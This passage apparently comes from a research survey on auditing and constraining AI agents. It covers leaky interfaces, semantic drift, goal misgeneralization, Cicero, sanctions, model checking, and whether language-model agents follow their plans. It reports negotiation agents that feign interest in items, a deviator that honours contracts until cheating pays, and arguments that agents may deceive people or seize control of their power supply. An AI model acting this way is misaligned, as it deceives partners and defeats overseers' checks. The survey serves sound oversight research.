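*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' scores to four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. Three of them scored between 0.052 and 0.108 for leakage between concepts and answer. The fourth, ECBM, had the lowest score, 0.0017, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so hiding extra information in the concepts would not have helped its predictions. An auditor who looked only at this score would have chosen the model whose concepts explain its answers least.

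*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) likewise treats such bypasses as a direct route for task information to influence predictions. In an agent, a module with access to the full context may not need the labelled plan. If the plan and the context usually support the same action, the module's behaviour will usually match the plan, and the auditor may notice the bypass only when the two conflict.

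*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in neural module networks, which answer a question by running a small program made of learned modules. To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, for example, a "find" module selects the dogs, a "filter" module keeps the black ones, a "count" module counts each group, and another module compares the counts. For 536 examples, experts marked the boxes in the picture that each module should have selected. The researchers scored the modules' selections against these boxes on a scale from 0 to 1.

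When the count module received the image features as well as the selection passed to it, the network answered correctly 71.2% of the time, but the modules scored only 0.11. In one case, "find" produced meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, yet "count" still returned the correct number, three. The count module had enough information to do the other modules' work, and nothing in training discouraged this.

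The defence is to withhold the context. A simpler count module with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the picture's features raised the score to 0.28, but accuracy fell to 69.6%. For questions about text, Subramanian and colleagues tested a module that could answer from the passage without intermediate steps. Removing it made the other modules more faithful but lowered performance from 63.5 to 60.8. These losses are moderate for answering questions about pictures and passages. A negotiating agent would lose much more performance, because it needs to see the board to discuss it.

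### Modules that do something other than their label

A score of 0.28 is still poor, given that perfect modules could have reached 0.89. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for every picture, so the remaining errors lay in the modules. Training had rewarded only the final answer, and the modules can split the work in many ways and still produce the same answer. If "find" picks out only the black dogs, "filter" has nothing left to do, but the count of black dogs is still right. An overseer reading the program would wrongly expect "find" to return all the dogs.

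The problem arose partly because the network represented each word together with its neighbours, so the module that received "llamas" could also detect "eating". In a picture of llamas that were not eating, it selected none of them. Hiding the neighbouring words fixed this example. Combining this change with training on pictures in which the correct boxes were known raised the overall score to 0.47, with an accuracy of 68.7%. This most faithful version lost 2.5 points of accuracy and got about halfway to the ceiling.

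With direct training on the modules' outputs, performance on text rose slightly from 65.3 to 65.7, and the modules' measured error fell from 11.2 to 6.5. This training required labels, and the researchers partly automated the work of producing them with rules. When they left out the modules for sorting and comparing, the "find" module did some of that work as well, and it missed one of the touchdown runs it was supposed to find. As with the missing concept, a gap in the labelled parts made the parts next to it less accurate.

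A system can perform well even when its modules don't do their assigned jobs. The network with the score of 0.11 was only half a point less accurate than a comparable model with no modules. In tests on longer or new kinds of programs, the least faithful visual network tended to generalise best. The opposite happened with text, where training the modules on their own outputs raised performance on unfamiliar comparisons from 32.3 to 78.3. Developers who select systems by performance may therefore get either faithful or unfaithful modules, and they have to test each module on its own job to find out which.

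### Joint training that changes what messages mean

An interface can mislead even without hidden information if two modules come to share a meaning that differs from the written one. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) analysed this in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* using a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message, without seeing the shape, and presses a button. Both receive a reward if the executor presses red for a triangle or blue for a square.

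Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the right message, and q the probability that the executor does what the message says. The expected reward is

p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

This equals 1 when both probabilities are 1, and also when both are 0. In the second case, the instructor sends "push blue" whenever it sees a triangle, and the executor presses red. The pair performs perfectly, but anyone who takes the messages literally will be wrong every time about which button the executor presses.

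Jacob and colleagues proved that joint training leads to this reversed code whenever p + q starts below 1. Suppose the executor starts out fairly good at English (q = 0.6) and the instructor starts out poor (p = 0.3). Training pushes p up in proportion to q − 0.5, which is 0.1, and pushes q down in proportion to 0.5 − p, which is 0.2. The executor loses its English because it adapts to the instructor's mistakes faster than the instructor corrects them.

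Their remedy is to train one executor with several instructors that have different tasks. In the small game, a second instructor receives a reward for the opposite pairing of shapes and buttons. If both instructors start the same, their early mistakes push the executor in opposite directions and cancel. An executor that starts with q above 0.5 then keeps the English meaning. The proof covers only agents that each have a single adjustable number.

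Jacob and colleagues also tried the method in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor chooses among 500 English commands and an executor controls the units. Both were first trained to imitate people, and together they won 30.3% of their games against scripted opponents. Training them jointly on wins alone raised this to 65.7%, but the executor increasingly built units the command didn't name. In the clearest case, it built spearmen when told to build swordmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so the executor won more often when it made this error, and training reinforced it.

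Across all unit types, the probabilities of building the wrong unit added up to 2.98 after joint training. Training with three versions of the game and three instructors lowered the sum to 1.98 and raised the win rate to 76.5%. This remedy reduced the drift but left much of it in place. It also requires several related tasks, and in one version of the game, with a larger training budget, agents trained this way won 83.5% of games, compared with 91.4% for ordinary joint training.

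The team also paired each executor with a new instructor trained only to imitate people. The jointly trained executor's win rate dropped from 65.7% to 48.4%. The new instructor was worse at strategy, so drift doesn't account for the whole drop. But the executor trained on several tasks had a 60.7% win rate with the same instructor, which suggests that it had kept more of the instructions' ordinary meaning. Auditors could use similar swaps on any agent whose modules can be replaced.

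#### The negotiation agents of 2017

An earlier paper, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), trained agents to negotiate in English over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own secret values for the items. The agents first learned from 5,808 human conversations, then practised against a partner to increase their scores. When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the agents' language drifted away from human language, so they froze the partner and followed every four updates for score with one that trained the agent to imitate people.

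These measures kept the agents understandable but did not fully preserve how they used words. The trained agent's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, a modest move away from human language that may partly reflect different choices about what to say. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from human conversations that negotiation usually stops after such words. If so, it was using "Deal" to end the bargaining rather than to accept an offer.

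The same agents sometimes pretended to want an item that had no value to them so they could later concede it. Their words kept their ordinary meaning, but what they said was false. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the only explicit objective was the score. An auditor who read that objective would have found it accurate but would not have learned about the deception.

Freezing the partner also led the agents to learn tactics that worked on an imitation of a person, such as repeating the same demand in new words, but real people often walked away. Agents trained only by imitation reached agreement with people in 76.5% of negotiations, compared with 57.2% for agents that had practised for score and also simulated the conversation ahead.

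### Learned goals that differ from the training objective

All the failures so far concern what passes between modules or how they divide the work. A single network can also learn to pursue an objective other than the one it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out the theory for a trained network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. It calls this objective the *mesa-objective* and the task of making it match the training objective *inner alignment*. The same actions may serve both objectives throughout training, in which case the training results would not show that the objectives differ.

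The standard experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin is always at the right end. When the researchers move it to a random place, the agent still avoids obstacles skilfully, but it often misses the coin and runs to the end of the level. The reward was correct and easy to read, but the agent had learned a behavior that only coincided with earning it during training.

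This result supports a weaker claim than the one in Hubinger and colleagues' theory. The CoinRun agent may have no internal search and no representation of a goal, only a strong habit of moving right. The difference hardly affects predictions of its behaviour on familiar levels, but it matters when an agent faces new obstacles, because a network that searches for ways to reach the wrong goal could find routes that a habit would not.

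More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. This defence took little effort, but the researchers already knew which coincidence to break. In a complex environment, many features may accompany the reward without anyone noticing.

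A later method requires less from the designers. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trains on levels with the coin at the right, then continues to learn without reward on levels with the coin elsewhere. The researchers report that this agent generalises to pursuing the coin, while a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels does not. But the method needs access to the new kind of level before deployment, so it cannot address surprises that first appear in use.

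Checking that I(A; H | Z, X) = 0 can't detect a wrong goal of this kind, because the goal may shape the plan before the plan reaches the interface, and the plan may then pass through the interface perfectly. Changing Z would also give the expected result, so this test would miss the wrong goal too. An auditor has to test the part that produces the plan, in situations where the intended objective and its likely substitutes would lead to different actions.

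### Which paths Cicero's design closes

Cicero's design prevents semantic drift between the planner and the dialogue model. Meta trained the two separately, so no shared reward could lead them to develop a private code. The drawback is that the dialogue model never learned from the results of its own messages. Bakhtin and colleagues cite both the negotiation agents and the MiniRTS experiments when they warn about self-play.

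The intents can also carry little hidden information. There are about 36 sets of orders to choose from for each player, so Cicero's own orders and the recipient's for the current turn together carry at most about 10 bits. Nothing in training rewarded the planner for using them as a code.

The value-based filter is a small bypass because it affects the wording of messages without changing the intent. The reverse experiment, which keeps the intent and board fixed but changes the value network, would reveal this because different messages would pass the filter. The filter removes at most three of eight candidates, so it can raise any one message's probability by a factor of at most 1.6.

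Shared context remains the main way for goals to bypass the intents. The dialogue model receives the board and all of Cicero's conversations, which are usually enough to produce a message that fits the plan, even without an intent. Auditors would learn more from positions where the intent conflicts with what the conversation suggests, especially those where Cicero plans to attack a friendly neighbour.

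The timing of messages has a similar weakness, which Meta's hand-written rules only partly make up for. One of these rules prompts a message when the initial plan involves cooperation or a joint attack on a common opponent. After the first two game years, it applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

Modules trained separately can still learn the same bias if their training data comes from a shared source. Cicero's dialogue model, scheduler and anchor policy all learned from human Diplomacy games on one website. If people there tended to distrust whoever played Turkey, each model could have picked up that tendency on its own. Cicero would then plan against Turkey and write to it coldly, even though no module had passed the preference to another.

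Cicero's modules keep to their named functions better than those in neural module networks, because each learned part had its own training target. This required extra labeling, since the human games came without any intents.

The design doesn't rule out a learned goal that differs from the scoring rule, but the explicit search limits how such a goal could affect play, because the value network only rates boards. The network learned entirely from practice games without dialogue, whereas every game with people includes it. Some of the network's estimates may depend on the absence of dialogue, much as the CoinRun agent depended on the position of the coin. As a first check, an auditor could run the network on mid-game boards from Meta's human games with dialogue and see whether its errors follow a pattern, such as consistently overrating one kind of alliance.

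## Using an explicit objective or plan to constrain an agent

An overseer who can read an agent's objective or plans can use them to limit what the agent does. The overseer can change the objective, reject plans before the agent carries them out, or prove in advance that the agent's decision-making program never makes certain choices. Some of this work is supported by mathematical proofs or thousands of simulated games, while some consists of proposals that nobody has built.

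| Intervention | What the overseer supplies | What it covers | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the objective | A new term or weight | Every option the agent compares | Errors in the agent's estimates |
| Ruling out plans | Rules, and a way to recognise when a plan breaks them | Each proposed action, before the agent carries it out | Harm that no rule describes |
| Proving properties | A property written in formal logic | Every possible run of the decision program | False beliefs, and actions that fail |

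### Punishing broken agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) changed the objective of some Diplomacy agents so that other agents would be worse off if they broke their agreements. Raising λ, by contrast, makes Cicero keep promises where people usually would.

The agents don't use English. They started as players of no-press Diplomacy, and the researchers gave them a formal way to make agreements about the next turn. A contract between players i and j is a pair

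D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the set of orders that i may still give, and Rⱼ is the same for j. A peace contract, for example, excludes moving into a province the other player occupies, entering or holding one of its supply centres, or helping another unit to do either. A stricter type of contract leaves each player exactly one set of orders. The agents look for contracts that benefit both sides by simulating what might happen with and without them. When contracts were binding, agents that could make the stricter type won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate.

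A "conditional deviator" signs a contract, assumes that its partner will comply, and then picks the best orders for itself, whether or not the contract allows them. When contracts were not binding, these agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced sanctioning agents. These keep their own contracts, but once player j has broken one, they rank their options for the rest of the game by

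Vᵢ(s′) − α · Vⱼ(s′)

Here Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the value function's estimates for the agent and for the deviator on a possible next board s′, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to lowering the deviator's value. The researchers used α = 1. Suppose one set of orders leads to 0.20 for the agent and 0.25 for the deviator, and another leads to 0.18 and 0.15. An agent that maximizes only its own value picks the first. At α = 1 the options score −0.05 and 0.03, so the sanctioning agent picks the second, giving up 0.02 to lower the deviator's value by 0.10. It would do the same at any α above 0.2.

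When most of the players were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did. The sanctioning agents could detect breaches without error because a contract is a set of orders, and they only had to check whether the partner's orders were in it. Cicero's messages are in English, so they can't be checked this exactly.

The researchers also built a deviator that keeps every contract until the gain from breaking one exceeds a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. After they tuned both thresholds against six sanctioning agents, it honoured 99.8% of its peace contracts and won only 1.7% more often than its opponents. It broke peace contracts on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns, and won 53% of the games in which it broke one.

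An auditor who had only this agent's record would probably call it honest, but its two thresholds show exactly when it will stop keeping its word. Sanctions had changed how often the agent would benefit from cheating, but not its objective.

Sanctions have other limits. Each contract covers only one turn, so a player can honour all its contracts while moving its armies into position for a later attack. Punishing a player that breaks a contract also leaves the punisher worse off, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to stable. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking contracts.

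Changing the objective required no retraining because the value function already returned an estimate for every player. Cicero's value network also returns a score for each of the seven players, so its planner could use the same formula. But the network was trained on games in which no player held this kind of grudge, so its estimates would not account for a long campaign of punishment.

### Proving what an agent will decide

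Proof is most practical when people have written the decision-making component as a program. In the *belief–desire–intention* (BDI) model, an agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These are all symbols that a person can read, as are the agent's plans, which specify what to do given a certain goal and certain beliefs.

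BDI agents also have the stability that Cicero's intents lack. Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that this stability makes the agents more predictable.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) verify such agents by *model checking*, in which a tool tests whether a logical property holds in every possible run of a system. Their tool runs the agent's actual program rather than a simplified model of it. They work out which perceptions the program can receive, then have the tool try all combinations, so they don't need to model the outside world in detail.

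This changes what they prove. An ordinary safety property is □¬bad, which means that nothing bad happens at any future moment. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□ B ¬bad

where B stands for what the agent believes. Taken literally, this requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

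One of their properties concerns a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors, and they use a variation of it in their search-and-rescue example:

B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually (◇) it either believes that the human is free or intends to free them. The intention operator I is true when "make_free" is among the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it. The property therefore guarantees that the robot will adopt a suitable plan unless it comes to believe the human is already free, though the plan may fail.

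The property also doesn't guarantee that the robot will notice anyone. When the robot doesn't believe there is a human in its square, it follows a plan to add the belief that the square is empty and move to an unchecked one. If its sensor misses a buried survivor, the robot will record the square as empty and drive away. The property still holds, because the robot never believed it had found anyone. To conclude that survivors will get help, an overseer must also assume that the sensors detect people correctly and that the robot's actions have their intended effects.

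Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects, and they want assumptions about the world stated separately so that users can see them. Their method is well suited to deciding whether a machine may replace a pilot, because that decision often depends on whether the machine would make the same choices as a person with the same information.

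Researchers still use this approach. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for the part of a robot that makes executive decisions. The paper adds that the check doesn't slow the robot down because it happens before operation, and that translating the properties into ordinary language would let people without formal training judge whether they are the right ones. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes extending the approach to probabilities, which also lets an agent query a model of its own choices while it is running.

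A model checker could prove much less about Cicero. It could treat the outputs of Cicero's neural networks like a robot's perceptions and prove facts that hold whatever those outputs are, such as that the planner always picks from its list of candidate orders. But whether Cicero betrays an ally depends on what the outputs are, so to rule out betrayal for certain, Meta would have had to add a rule that overrides them.

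### Ruling out plans before the agent acts

#### GRACE: reasons as rules

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose putting an agent's moral limits in a separate module. They object to agents in which a single network both pursues the task and respects moral limits, because nobody can inspect or dispute those limits separately. In GRACE, a moral module determines which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can be any existing agent, chooses a specific action within those types. A guard then checks that the action is of a permissible type and blocks it if it isn't.

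The moral module contains rules that link facts to types of action, and an order of priority. Jahn and colleagues describe a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect private data, and it must follow the patient's explicit wishes, which take priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classifies the patient's location as private data but has no rule about danger. Protecting the data is therefore the only permissible type of action, so the assistant does nothing.

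A human adviser then objects that the assistant should have reported the risk. The moral module adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above privacy. The correction is specific, anyone can read it, and it applies to all later patients, but it came only after the failure.

In the next conversation, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with this request, and nothing ranks one above the other, so the moral module permits both reporting the risk and staying silent. This leaves the hardest moral question to the decision-making module, the component that GRACE was meant to constrain. That module may weigh the danger sensibly, or it may favour whichever action suits its task. An auditor could at least see that this had happened, because the list of permissible actions would contain two that conflict.

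If the assistant decides to report the risk, the guard checks, for example, that the number it is calling is an emergency number. That is easy to verify, but many actions have uncertain consequences, and Jahn and colleagues accept that for those the check may be "probabilistic at best". They mention two proof-of-concept implementations, but the therapy case is a worked example without measurements. They leave to future studies the loss of performance, the reliability of the constraints and the use of advice from real people.

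#### Chimera: a guardian and a forecast

Chimera has been tested more, though only in simulation. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Akarlar (2025) had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, run a simulated online shop for 52 weeks by setting its prices and advertising budget. A component called the Guardian checks each of GPT-4o's proposals against fixed rules. For example, the price may not exceed $150 or rise by more than 50% in a week. If a proposal breaks a rule, the Guardian replaces it with a similar one that is permitted. Chimera also has a causal model, which forecasts how a proposal would affect profit and customers' trust in the brand.

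Akarlar wrote a formal specification of the Guardian and had a model checker test it over 52 weeks. One property it verified was simply

price ≤ 150

The checker examined about 174 million states and found no violations. It tried only four price changes and six advertising budgets, whereas the language model can propose any number. The price cap still holds for every proposal, because the specification replaces any price above the cap with the cap itself. More importantly, the checker tested the specification, not the code that ran in the shop, so it would miss a mistake in translating one into the other.

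The simulations compared GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with the Guardian, and the full system. Some runs used balanced instructions, while others emphasised sales volume or profit margins.

| Instructions | Measure | GPT-4o alone | With Guardian | Full Chimera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Profit | $1.34m | $1.69m | $1.89m |
| | Change in trust | −7.1% | −2.9% | +10.0% |
| Volume | Profit | −$0.10m | $0.66m | $1.52m |
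| | Change in trust | +5.7% | +2.9% | +1.8% |
| Margin | Profit | $1.62m | $1.69m | $1.96m |
| | Change in trust | −32.8% | −10.0% | +10.8% |

The agent with the Guardian broke no rules, while GPT-4o alone broke rules 82.7% of the time when told to pursue volume. Yet under the margin instructions, this agent lost 10% of its customers' trust without breaking a rule, because no rule mentioned trust. Under the volume instructions, it kept proposing steep discounts, and the Guardian kept raising the prices until they were barely profitable. The rules limited the damage from a badly chosen goal, but the agent still pursued that goal as far as they allowed.

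The results for the full system are harder to interpret because the agents received different instructions. Akarlar told Chimera to maximise both profit and trust in every run, and added the emphasis on volume or margin only as background. The other agents received the one-sided goal itself. Some of Chimera's advantage in the volume and margin runs may come from its better instructions rather than its architecture. In the balanced runs, which are a fairer test, Chimera earned about 12% more than the agent with only the Guardian. All results come from a single random seed. Akarlar also gives two different figures, 32.8% and 48.6%, for the fall in trust with GPT-4o alone under the margin instructions.

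Chimera also has an explicit number that sets how many dollars a gain in trust is worth to its owner. Akarlar presents it as a way to trade profit for trust, but raising it didn't consistently increase trust. Going from $50,000 to $150,000 lowered profit from $2.22 million to $1.97 million and also lowered final trust, from 0.835 to 0.769. At $300,000, trust reached 0.846. Some of this may be chance because each setting was run only once, but the number is not yet a reliable control, even though anyone can read and change it.

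### LeCun's fixed cost and learned critic

LeCun's 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", proposes building the objective into an agent permanently. A module called the *intrinsic cost* takes the current or predicted state of the world and returns a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. People design this module, and LeCun requires that neither training nor outside modification can change it, to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. A *trainable critic* learns to estimate future costs. The two modules correspond roughly to Cicero's scoring rule and value network.

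If the cost were fixed, training could not change it, but an overseer who found a mistake in it could not correct it either. LeCun's design leaves some flexibility, since a configurator module can adjust the cost to produce different behaviour at different times.

Byrnes argues that this design shifts the hard problem to writing the cost function and training the critic. LeCun's examples of costs include hunger, pain and a lack of novelty. An agent whose objective is to avoid running out of power has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it, and may deceive them or seek control over its own power supply.

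Byrnes gives two reasons why leaving such drives out may not solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity in order to learn, and useful goals cause the same trouble, because resources and freedom from interference also help an agent design a better solar cell. LeCun has argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. That may be true, but Byrnes's argument requires only that control be useful for almost any goal.

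LeCun also suggests costs that would make an agent kind, such as a low cost when it perceives joy in people nearby. Because nobody knows how to write a formula for joy, Byrnes supposes that people would rate video frames for joy, pain and praise, train a network on the ratings and then freeze it, though he acknowledges that this is a guess at what LeCun had in mind. On this reading, the "hard-wired" cost contains a learned network whose errors later training would not correct.

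The agent's search would then make those errors worse. If certain textures in a video made the network give a very high score for joy, the agent could learn to produce such videos and watch them on a loop. The critic has the same weakness, since an agent that compares many strange plans will tend to favour those whose cost the critic underestimates.

Some readers of the essay replied that the cost module would receive the internal variables of the agent's world model, not raw video. That could make the network's task easier, but people would have to label variables they may not understand. Those variables would also change as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed the same, so its inputs could gradually lose their meaning. One suggestion is to let the world model change only very slowly and to revise the cost between versions of the agent. The guardrail objectives in LeCun's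 later versions don't remove the difficulty, because someone must still define what each one measures.

Nobody has built the full architecture, so this dispute has not been tested in practice. Byrnes's objection is strongest for costs such as joy, and weaker for quantities that an instrument can measure, such as the force a robot arm applies. Cicero avoids half of the problem because its scoring rule is an exact formula. Its value network can still be wrong, but the planner considers only a short list of human-like orders, so it has few chances to find positions that the network badly overrates. A planner that searched more widely might play better, but it would also find more of the network's errors.

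### What a check can express, and what it costs

All of these methods depend on someone specifying the right thing to check. Prices and game orders are easy to specify and can be checked exactly. Harm, manipulation and betrayal are closer to what overseers care about, but recognising them usually requires a learned model or a human judge, so the check is only as good as that judgement. A formal proof doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't verify the meaning of terms such as "found_human".

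Meta could have required Cicero to keep any orders in the intent behind a message it had already sent that turn, unless it first warned the recipient. Intents and final orders use the same notation, so a program could enforce this rule exactly. But the rule would also bind Cicero to orders that the message didn't mention, and it would not stop Cicero from breaking alliances or promises about the following year.

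Such a rule would probably make Cicero weaker. The agents that always kept their contracts lost heavily to agents that didn't, until they could also punish those agents. A rule that binds only one player can leave that player open to exploitation, and overseers may then feel pressure to relax the rule. In Chimera's shop, by contrast, the Guardian's rules raised profits under all three sets of instructions, because they prevented mistakes that hurt the agent itself.

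The engineering work and computing time are easier to estimate. Akarlar spent about 40 hours specifying and verifying the Guardian, and the full Chimera system took 2.8 seconds per decision, compared with 0.7 for the language model alone. That is fast enough for setting weekly prices but could rule out high-frequency trading. Dennis and colleagues say that checking an agent's real program is typically much slower than checking a model of it. Nowaczyk, who favours modular designs, accepts that connecting specialised modules and keeping their versions compatible adds work. Overseers would also have to repeat part of this work whenever they changed the rules or gave the agent new kinds of action.

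## Written goals and reasoning in language-model agents

Cicero's planner passes a list of orders to a separate dialogue model. In a language-model agent, the goal and the plan are ordinary text, and the same network writes the plan, reads it back and chooses the next action. An overseer can read more than in Cicero, including reasons, doubts and intentions for later steps, in plain English. But a language-model agent follows its written plan only as far as its training makes it, whereas Cicero's orders match its latest intent because a program submits them.

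### One pass through the agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from charging customers twice when they reload the payment page. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the usual loop such an agent follows. An ordinary program combines the user's goal, standing rules and notes from earlier steps into a context. The language model reads this context and proposes a next step, such as opening the file that handles payments. The program checks the proposal against its rules, carries it out and adds the result to the notes. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops the loop.

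Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the network's part of the loop as

ã ~ π(· | o, m; θ)

Here ã is the proposed action, o is what the agent has just observed, m is what the program has retrieved from memory, and θ is the network's trained weights. Unlike Cicero's final rule, which has a term for the expected score, this formula has no symbol for the goal, so a goal can influence the action only through the text in o and m or through the weights.

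| Step | What the text states | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Building the context | The request, the rules and earlier notes | Which notes matter, if the network selects them |
| Planning | The plan | How to interpret the request, and what to do about anything it leaves out |
| Acting | The action and its details | Whether the action follows the plan |
| Updating the notes | The result, often as a summary | What the summary omits |
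| Stopping | The final report | What counts as finished |

The developer doesn't say in the request whether the agent may delete a failing test, rewrite other parts of the shop or try its repair on live payments. How the agent handles each of these will depend largely on habits and preferences from training.

### The argument that written goals make agents safer

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that language-model agents with written goals are much easier to align than agents that learn their goals through reinforcement learning. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory that includes its goals, and a file that records what it observes. A language model rates these observations for importance, draws general conclusions from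 them and writes a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up wanting to run in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for their votes.

The first of the argument's three premises is that people can state a goal in words instead of encoding it in a reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a case in which researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The researchers rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. People could instead tell a language agent to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and its network would have enough common sense to rule out flipping the brick as a solution.

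The second premise is that language agents can tell means from ends. An agent trained to open chests with keys, in an environment where keys were scarce, kept collecting them even when it had more than it needed. A language agent that knows what keys are for would have no reason to do this. Such an agent could also be told whether colour or shape matters, even if the two had always occurred together in its experience.

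According to the third premise, overseers can learn what a language agent wants and plans by reading its files. The program assigns the sentences in those files their roles as beliefs, desires and plans, so a reader can explain the agent's behaviour much as they would a person's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network itself remains hard to interpret, but point out that people also explain each other's actions without understanding neurons.

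Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much this could matter with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He gives a probability of 0.4 that safe systems with general, human-level abilities will be much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones. He then gives 0.65 that some of these systems will meet conditions that make them seek power, 0.4 that their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity, and 0.95 that this would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second, which lowers the product to about 0.05%. With milder reductions, it is 1.9%.

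The sizes of these reductions are judgements, not measurements, and they aren't independent. The first number falls because people can state goals in words, and the third because people can read dangerous plans and stop them. Both reductions would shrink if the text turned out to be a poor guide to what drives an agent. The estimate covers only the loss of human control. In a later reply to a critic who raised the danger of deliberate misuse, Kirk-Giannini stressed that the paper's central claim concerns misalignment.

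### Goals in the underlying network

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an objection that threatens all three premises. They imagine an agent built on a much more advanced network, which they call GPT-10, that has developed goals of its own. Asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write what looks like a party plan but secretly serves those goals.

They reply that this would be very difficult for the network. It isn't told that its answers control an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works, so it has no reason to mislead and no way to work out which answers would steer the agent toward a particular goal. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

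The first part of this reply no longer describes typical agents. Alenezi notes that recent models have built-in support for calling tools, and Xu describes training on records of tool calls and their results as a common way to prepare a network to use tools. Developers also tell the network what it is doing, as in the experiments below, where the prompts describe a trading job or a software repair and the available actions. A network with goals of its own would therefore have most of the information that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed it would lack.

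The point about memory is stronger, but it applies only to schemes that need to keep track of something, and a constant preference does not. If the network slightly favours one supplier when comparing prices, it will do so on every pass through the loop, because the same weights produce each answer. The agent's notes would contain a series of reasonable purchases and no plan to favour anyone.

The paper also contains a counterexample to its second premise. It lists InstructGPT among its cases of agents that learned the wrong goal. This language model was trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and it later explained how to steal without getting caught. If a language model can learn the wrong goal in training, an agent built on it can inherit that goal, no matter how clearly someone words the request.

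Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest further safeguards. Developers could keep an older, well-understood network and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. They could also require ten copies of the network to recommend the same plan, or have a weaker model grade each plan for danger and block those that fail. But ten copies would share any preference in their weights, so a different model makes a better check. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked why it didn't discuss attacks on the underlying model. Such attacks had worried the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in similar work and led him to propose resource-intensive defences.

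### How often agents follow their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested directly whether agents follow their plans. They had three open language models choose a type of plan, write the plan and then carry out the task in the usual loop, with the plan in the context. A rule-based checker compared the plan's steps with the agent's actions. It counted a plan as preserved only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, though other actions could come in between.

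| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Steps on web pages (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Tasks on working websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

In the household tasks, the models preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

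These numbers probably overstate the problem for an auditor. If an agent plans to search two cupboards and finds the mug in the first, it has good reason to skip the second, but the checker would count the plan as broken. People also found it hard to say what counts as following a plan. On 100 household runs, two human annotators agreed at κ = 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the checker agreed with them about equally well. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the drop for longer plans is large and appears with all three models.

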